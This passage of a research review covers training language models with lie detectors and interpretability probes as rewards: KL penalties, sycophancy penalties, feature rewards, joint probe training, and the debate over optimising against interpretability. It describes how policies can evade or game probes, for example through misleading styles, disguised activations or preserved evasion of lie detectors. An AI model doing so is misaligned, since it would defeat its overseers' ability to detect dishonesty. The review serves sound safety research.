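Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, choosing training methods with little exploration, applying a strong KL penalty to keep the model close to an honest reference model, and monitoring with a separate detector that is not used for labelling. They doubt that the penalty is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values of β, the penalty's weight.

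Several recent training recipes support that doubt. *LoongRL* (2025), which trains models to reason over long documents, uses β = 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model trained with β = 0. Its developers dropped the penalty partly because the policy moved far from its starting point with or without it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two larger projects from 2025 that also trained without a penalty. One team argued that a large divergence is acceptable if it supports better reasoning.

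These coefficients are not directly comparable, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the objective as dividing β by ten. Lambert explains that implementations also apply the penalty in different places: standard RLHF subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO usually adds it to the training loss. The distance the policy moves from its reference model is more informative. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that their target divergence of 0.15 was twice the 0.075 that Ettinger and colleagues reported at the end of a 2025 training run. Some modern policies may therefore stay fairly close to their reference model even if β is small. If Gao and colleagues are right that a penalty works like early stopping, developers could also limit the distance by training for less time.

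A strong penalty is easier to justify when fallible graders supply the labels than when a program checks the answers. Developers could keep the penalty for the preference stage and relax it for mathematics and code. But the model's honesty would then have to survive the later training, and neither Cundy and Gleave nor Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether it does. A later stage would also need a new reference model. If developers used the previous stage's policy, the penalty would preserve any evasion that policy had already learned.

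## Using probes as rewards and training probes together with the model

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector affected the policy only through the labels on its training data. Developers can also include a probe's score in the reward for every response the policy writes during training. Or they can train the probe and the model together, which makes the model's activations easier to read. These designs differ in which model's activations the probe reads and which components training updates.

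| Design | Activations the probe reads | What training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy penalty | A separate reward model's | Nothing, because the score only selects among responses |
| Feature rewards | The frozen original model's | The policy |
| Correctness probe as the reward | The policy's own | The policy |
| Joint training | The model's own | The probe and the model |

A probe that reads a reward model or a frozen copy of the original model gives a score that depends only on the text, as Cundy and Gleave's detector does, so the policy can raise the score only by changing what it writes. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, the score also depends on what the policy represents, so two policies can get different scores for the same text. A frozen copy is a reasonable substitute for the policy early in training, when the two represent nearly the same things.

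### A sycophancy penalty inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations. The probe gives each response a score S, which is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others, and the new reward is

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · S(x, y)

They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward, on average, among responses to the same prompt. If the original reward typically varies by 1 and the probe's score by 2, λ is 0.375. A response that scores 4 higher for sycophancy then needs an original reward 1.5 higher to be selected.

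The researchers trained the probe on about 400 examples. Some were survey questions on which the sycophantic reply agrees with the user's opinion. To avoid penalising agreement with users who are right, they added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and counted a reply as sycophantic only if the user and the reply were both wrong. They kept only reviews that a small Llama 2 model classified correctly when the user gave no opinion, so the wrong replies are less likely to be due to ignorance.

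In the main test, OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems. The user claimed to like each poem, claimed to dislike it or gave no opinion. The researchers measured how often a comment was more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user gave no opinion. They did the same for claimed dislike and subtracted the second rate from the first. For Starling-LM, a model fine-tuned from OpenChat-3.5, the rates were 70% for claimed liking and 7% for claimed dislike, a gap of 63 points. When the researchers selected OpenChat's comments with UltraRM, a public reward model, the gap widened as N rose to 32, but it narrowed when they added the penalty. When they selected comments with another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and narrowed further with it.

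This experiment did not update any model's parameters, so no policy could learn what the probe gets wrong. The probe's training data also included comments on poems, with neutral feedback as the non-sycophantic example. The penalty may therefore have worked partly by selecting bland comments, which would narrow the gap without making the feedback more accurate.

### Feature rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probe scores to train a policy. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). Goodfire argues for such methods more generally in *intentional design*, which compares ordinary training to a control system without feedback, because developers train a model and evaluate it before adjusting the next attempt.

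The policy started as Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, and the prompts asked for long answers full of names, dates and numbers. To get training labels for the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the checkable claims from Gemma's answers and look them up on the web. An average answer contained about 65 claims, of which Gemini marked about 15 as unsupported. The method then has five steps:

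1. A localisation probe reads the activations at each token and marks where each claim begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. Its AUROC was 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked out.
3. If that probability is high enough, the policy sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage to carry out the choice.
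4. A reward probe estimates the probability that the passage resolved the error. One such probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. The researchers multiply the result by ratings from the original Gemma for whether the passage is legible and on topic.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to write passages with higher rewards.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of the frozen original Gemma as it processes the policy's passage. In one example the researchers selected, the policy writes that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series, interrupts itself to check, and changes the number to seven.

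Corrections were much harder than retractions. Before training, Gemma tried to correct 48% of the unsupported claims, and only 15% of those corrections fixed the error without adding a new one. It retracted 13% of the claims, and 69% of those retractions identified the error properly. As with the probe of Xi and colleagues, a sign that an answer was doubtful often did not reveal the right answer. The researchers therefore trained the policy towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions so it would learn both.

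### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The trained system hallucinated 58% less than the original model when the probes were running and the best of 32 passages was selected for each flagged claim. Out of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the trained policy avoided 10 without the probes. Another 35 disappeared because earlier corrections in the answer made the model less likely to hallucinate in what it wrote next. Corrections and retractions resolved a further 13, which left 42.

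Much of the improvement came from the probing harness. The untrained model with the same harness, including corrections inserted into its answers, hallucinated about 31% less. Training therefore contributed most of the remaining 27 points, and selecting among 32 passages contributed a small part. Using the trained model without the harness would give only the 10% reduction.

That 10% is still the best evidence that the training changed what the model says unprompted. The rewards applied only to passages about flagged claims, never to the original answers, so learning to review claims apparently made the model slightly less likely to make false ones. Its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, against 63.6 before, so it did not improve by saying less. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, although accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

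Goodfire's researchers measured these results themselves. They used Gemini for both the training labels and the final grades, with largely the same prompts and tools, and also checked samples by hand. But if Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will learn the mistake, the policy will learn it from the probes, and the evaluation will count it as a success.

The main practical advantage of probe rewards is their lower cost. Computing them for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade every passage with web search. Training the probes first required a large set of labels from Gemini, including more than 500,000 for corrections, but developers can reuse a trained probe.

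The probes also chose among 256 passages from the untrained model better than Gemma did when it rated them from 1 to 10, by nearly 15 percentage points in successful interventions. As in the *Inside-Out* comparison, the probes had the benefit of labels that the model's own ratings did not have.

The share of passages that Gemini judged successful rose during training, which suggests that the policy was not succeeding by fooling the reward probes. Prasad and colleagues conclude that good interventions were easier to learn in this case than ways to evade the probes, but acknowledge that further optimisation could change that.

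Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, combined an internal signal with a check against reference answers. Their system answers questions from supplied documents. A small network estimates the risk of hallucination from the size of selected attention heads' outputs, and the reward is

R = α · F1 − λ · H

where F1 measures how much the answer overlaps with the reference and H is the estimated risk. The network learned from true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and then stayed frozen. Training updated only small adapters added to a frozen language model.

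The share of answers containing unsupported claims was lower than with the strongest similar system, by 10.7 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 5.6 for Llama 3 8B and 3.3 for Llama 2 13B. The overlap term probably made the internal signal safer to use, because an answer that wrongly received a low risk estimate would still lose reward if it didn't match the reference. The overlap term offers less protection when a correct answer also includes invented details.

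### When a good probe makes a bad reward

A probe can judge existing responses very well and still fail as a training target. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to combine three or four numbers into an equation with a given result. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. After this training, a probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be right. Using the probe to choose among 16 responses raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

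But when they used the probe's score as the reward instead of the checker, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, or by 22 points when they started from the fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning. The policy had learned to produce features of style and structure that accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data.

An example shows how this can happen despite the high AUROC. Suppose 55% of the reference model's responses are right and the probe scores them 0.9. Another 44% are wrong and score 0.1. The last 1% are also wrong, but have a style that the probe wrongly associates with correctness, so they score 1. The probe's AUROC is 0.98. Under the formula for the idealised policy, accuracy rises from 55% to 84% at β = 0.5, because training mostly removes the ordinary wrong responses. At β = 0.02, accuracy falls to 27%, because the rare style makes up 73% of responses.

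Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the checker's, which was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong one and 0 for no readable answer. A wrong answer can then earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score. The combined reward raised accuracy slightly over the checker alone, but the increase was not statistically significant. This method also requires a checker, and developers would most like to use probes where they don't have one.

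In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, another Stanford course report, Carneiro found a similar problem with sycophancy. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait. When Carneiro included a sycophancy measure based on such a vector in the reward, the measure fell more than one standard deviation below the original model's level. But the answers' deference, as rated by a language model, did not change significantly. Carneiro stresses that the effects were small and came from one model and one task, and does not conclude that adding probes to rewards is a bad strategy.

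These student reports show that probe rewards can fail, but give little evidence of how often. RLFR used a much larger model, far more labels and additional checks on the text, and its probes read a frozen model. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time in the same experiment, so it isn't clear which of them prevented a similar collapse.

### What the policy can change to raise its score

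When the reward depends on the policy's own activations h, the gradient of the expected reward gains a second term:

∇E[r(x, y, h)] = E[r(x, y, h) · ∇log π(y | x)] + E[∇r(x, y, h)]

The new term changes the activations behind a response so that the probe gives it a better score, even if the words stay the same. Standard methods such as GRPO treat each reward as a fixed number and use only the first term.

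This affects how a model can learn to evade the probe. With fixed parameters, the text determines the activations, so GRPO cannot directly reward a policy for representing the same text differently. It can reward the policy for writing text whose activations the probe misreads, including reasoning that changes the activations at the final answer. If developers instead pass gradients from the probe's score back into the model, training can also change the representation directly. A model that answers "Sydney" could then learn to produce activations that the probe reads as favouring Sydney, while still representing Canberra in some other form.

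A KL penalty compares only output probabilities, so it does not penalize a policy for moving its activations in a direction that later layers ignore. The penalty should therefore be most useful when the probe reads the activations of a frozen model.

Even with GRPO, training can change the policy's representations as a side effect, since the same parameters produce the activations and the words. Yeung and Ramaswamy found a possible sign of this. Before they used the probe as a reward, moving the activations along its direction affected accuracy about as much as moving them in a random direction. Afterwards, moving them along the probe's direction gave accuracy 8 points higher than moving them in a random direction. The effect is modest and comes from one small model, but it suggests that rewarding a probe's score can change how the probe's direction affects the model's output.

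Prasad and colleagues looked for such changes in RLFR by running the reward probes on the trained policy's activations instead of the original model's. Selection among 32 passages worked about equally well with either set of activations. This suggests that the probes remain usable after training, but the result comes from a single run. The reward was also computed from the frozen model, so training did not directly reward the policy for disguising its own activations.

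### Training a probe and a model together

Joint training can also send gradients from a probe into the model for a different purpose. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date or citation in existing answers as supported or not. Their prompts later became the main training data for RLFR.

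The simplest version is a linear probe on a late layer, which estimates for each token the probability that it belongs to a hallucinated item. The stronger version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of additional parameters that alter the model's earlier layers. The loss for both together is

L = (1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_reg

L_probe measures the probe's errors. It combines an average over tokens with a term based on the highest score within each labeled item. In a false phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so a high score there is enough. For a supported item, every token should score low. L_reg limits the damage to the model, either by continuing next-token training or by penalising KL divergence from the original model.

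The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy is a baseline that samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they vary.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

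Unlike semantic entropy, the probes learned from labeled examples, so part of the gap reflects the extra data. In a fairer comparison, Obeso and colleagues asked models whether sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination, and the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Fine-tuning the models on the same kind of labels to answer this question improved the result only slightly. Adapters trained with a probe did better, although Obeso and colleagues note that training the models' verbal answers differently might also have worked better.

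The labels were imperfect. When the researchers inserted known errors into passages based on Wikipedia, the labeling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probe with adapters for the 70B model found about 72% of the labeled hallucinations in long factual answers at a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported items.

### Keeping the model's behaviour while improving the probe

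Unrestricted joint training made the model worse. The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Win rate" is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, and AUROC is measured on long factual answers.

| Training | KL divergence | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe only | 0 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no regularisation | 0.105 | 35.9 | 63.4 | 0.894 |
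| Next-token training, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4 | 67.4 | 0.894 |
| Next-token training, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2 | 72.1 | 0.888 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5 | 67.6 | 0.894 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 0.890 |

Weighting the probe's loss and the KL penalty equally kept about 90% of the improvement in AUROC and barely changed the model's outputs. Next-token training was less reliable, since giving it more weight didn't consistently reduce the divergence. A model trained this way can fit the training text closely and still move away from its original behaviour. Obeso and colleagues therefore recommend the KL penalty.

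The recommended setting makes the model's errors easier for the probe to detect but does little to make the model's answers acknowledge them. A program still has to act on the probe's score. In one test, the researchers stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever any token scored above 0.5 and replaced the answer with an abstention. This cut the share of questions the model attempted, in a set of difficult factual questions, from 76% to 19%. Wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% of all questions, and right answers fell from 21% to 10%.

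Some jointly trained models wrote more cautiously. In one example, a model still named the wrong referee but added that it could not confirm the name. In another, a model said it couldn't solve an anagram to which the original model had given an impossible answer. Nobody had trained the models to hedge, so this could mean that making uncertainty easier for a probe to read also makes it easier for the model to use when it writes.

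The evidence for this is anecdotal, because Obeso and colleagues published examples without measuring how often the change happened. They saw it only with very light regularisation and a probe on the last layer. A last-layer probe reads the same activations that the model uses to choose its next token, so training those activations to carry a warning could plausibly affect the wording. But light regularisation also made the 8B model's answers clearly worse in the main experiments, so some of the caution could reflect a general loss of confidence or detail. A proper test would compare how often the model abstains on questions it can answer and on questions it can't.

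Joint training gives the model a different incentive from a probe reward. In joint training, the text and its labels are fixed, so the model lowers the loss by helping the probe give the right score, which for a false date is a high one. With a probe reward, the model gets a higher reward when the probe gives a date a low score, whether or not the date is false. The success of joint training is therefore weak evidence that the resulting probe would stay accurate when used as a reward.

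### The dispute over interpretability in the training loop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised the general objection in 2022 that a model trained against a detector of unwanted thoughts can improve its score by having fewer of them or by having ones that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training with interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". OpenAI has said that it takes a related precaution with reasoning models, keeping their reasoning text from the automated graders used in training.

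*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes both writers and accepts the objection for language models. Byrnes argues, however, that it need not apply to every learning system. People feel distress when they believe a faraway friend is suffering, even if they see and hear nothing of it. He takes this as evidence that the brain computes some of its rewards from its own beliefs, much as a developer might compute a reward from a probe.

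In Byrnes's account, the brain avoids the obvious failure because it stores beliefs and desires separately. It updates beliefs to predict events better, and it uses rewards to change what a person wants. A reward that depends on the belief that a friend is suffering can therefore make someone want to help, but it doesn't directly train them to stop believing it.

Byrnes added a qualification on 13 February 2026. Suppose a system already has two plans for deceiving people, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. The reward won't directly create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make the system more likely to try it again. The system might also arrive at an undetected plan gradually, through plans that only partly evade the probe. He still considers such a system much less obviously doomed than a language model trained against a probe, because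 the reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs that the probe reads.

Language models have no such clear division, which Byrnes calls a huge difference from brains. A commenter on his post suggested gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen parameters, so that rewards from a probe would change only the parameters responsible for a model's desires. The commenter pointed out that such parameters may not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable.

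RLFR partly achieves the separation by freezing the model that its probes read. Training then can't alter that model's representations, but Byrnes's qualification still applies. If the policy happens to write a false correction that the frozen model represents as sound, the reward will reinforce it. The frozen model may also fall behind the policy, so if later training teaches the policy a new fact, a probe on the frozen model could penalise the policy for stating it correctly.

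Another commenter, who cited the cautious models from joint training, proposed retraining the probe at every step of reinforcement learning. In the example of the rare misleading style, about one in 100 sampled responses would be misleading at the start, but about 73 in 100 would be once the policy had exploited the error at β = 0.02. Labeling the policy's current responses would therefore expose the problem quickly, and a retrained probe could stop rewarding the style.

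But retraining requires a steady supply of labels from someone who isn't fooled. Frequent labelling would also reduce the cost advantage, although developers could label a small sample and let the probe score the rest. A third suggestion on the same post was to rebuild the probe continually from examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, and to pass gradients through that construction so that the probe follows the representation as it changes. Its proposer recognised that a linear probe would still fail if the model came to encode the distinction nonlinearly.

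Training against a probe also makes auditing harder. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends such research, but describes a common fear that the training won't work reliably and will break tools developers need to detect scheming. A low probe score is weaker evidence of honesty after training has rewarded the policy for low scores. Developers could check the result with a separate detector, as Cundy and Gleave recommend, but it may share the training probe's errors if both learned from the same labels.
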